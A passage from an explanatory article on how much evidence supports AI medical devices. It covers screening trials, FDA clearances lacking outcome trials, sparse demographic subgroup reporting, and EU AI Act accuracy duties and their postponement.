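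A fallback also requires people who can do the job without the software. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, experienced doctors there found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The doctors may have become less attentive or lost some skill, but the patients may also have differed between the two periods.

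Human checks can still be useful. In MASAI, radiologists who used the software found more cancers than those who didn't, despite any errors it led them into. But that is evidence only for a procedure in which at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to send radiologists only the mammograms that the software rates as high-risk. In a study of 30,724 past examinations, this would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer for every 6,000 women screened. The reduced workload might justify the missed cancers, but MASAI didn't test this procedure.

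Some systems work with no human check. Sánchez describes a trial of one that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy. In 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed in advance. Removing the human check removes the risk that everyone relies on one that doesn't work. This risk arose in British police searches, where officials defended a low face-matching threshold by pointing to human checks that have let some false matches through.

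### What regulators ask for and what they get

Few AI medical devices have evidence like MASAI's. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only three had been tested on patient outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but the argument that outcome trials make explanations unnecessary currently applies to very few devices.

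Lunde partly blames the approval process, which lets companies rely on a device's similarity to one already on the market. Information about simpler tests is often missing too. Researchers found clinical performance studies for only 505 of 903 devices at the time of clearance (Hayes, 2025, *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*).

Results for separate patient groups are rarer still. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report results by group.

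Without separate results for each patient group, buyers can't rule out large differences in performance between groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that if women make up 47% of the patients with the disease, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% for women.

Publishing more results wouldn't always be enough, because many studies are too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that in a population where 10% have tuberculosis, a study needs about 2,800 patients to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points for women and men separately. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may have been too small to compare women and men.

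Since 2021, the FDA has encouraged companies to use representative data. According to OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA-cleared clinical AI or machine learning devices for dementia*, guidance from 2025 suggests that companies report demographic data or justify leaving it out. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the 20 products had results for different makes of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on one make and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

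The European Union's AI Act has broader requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their use. Developers have to state the accuracy in the instructions and protect the system against faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans, and, where relevant, against adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure rate, so much will depend on how technical standards and regulators define "appropriate". Another article requires developers to describe performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

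These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act originally put most medical devices that use AI in this group.
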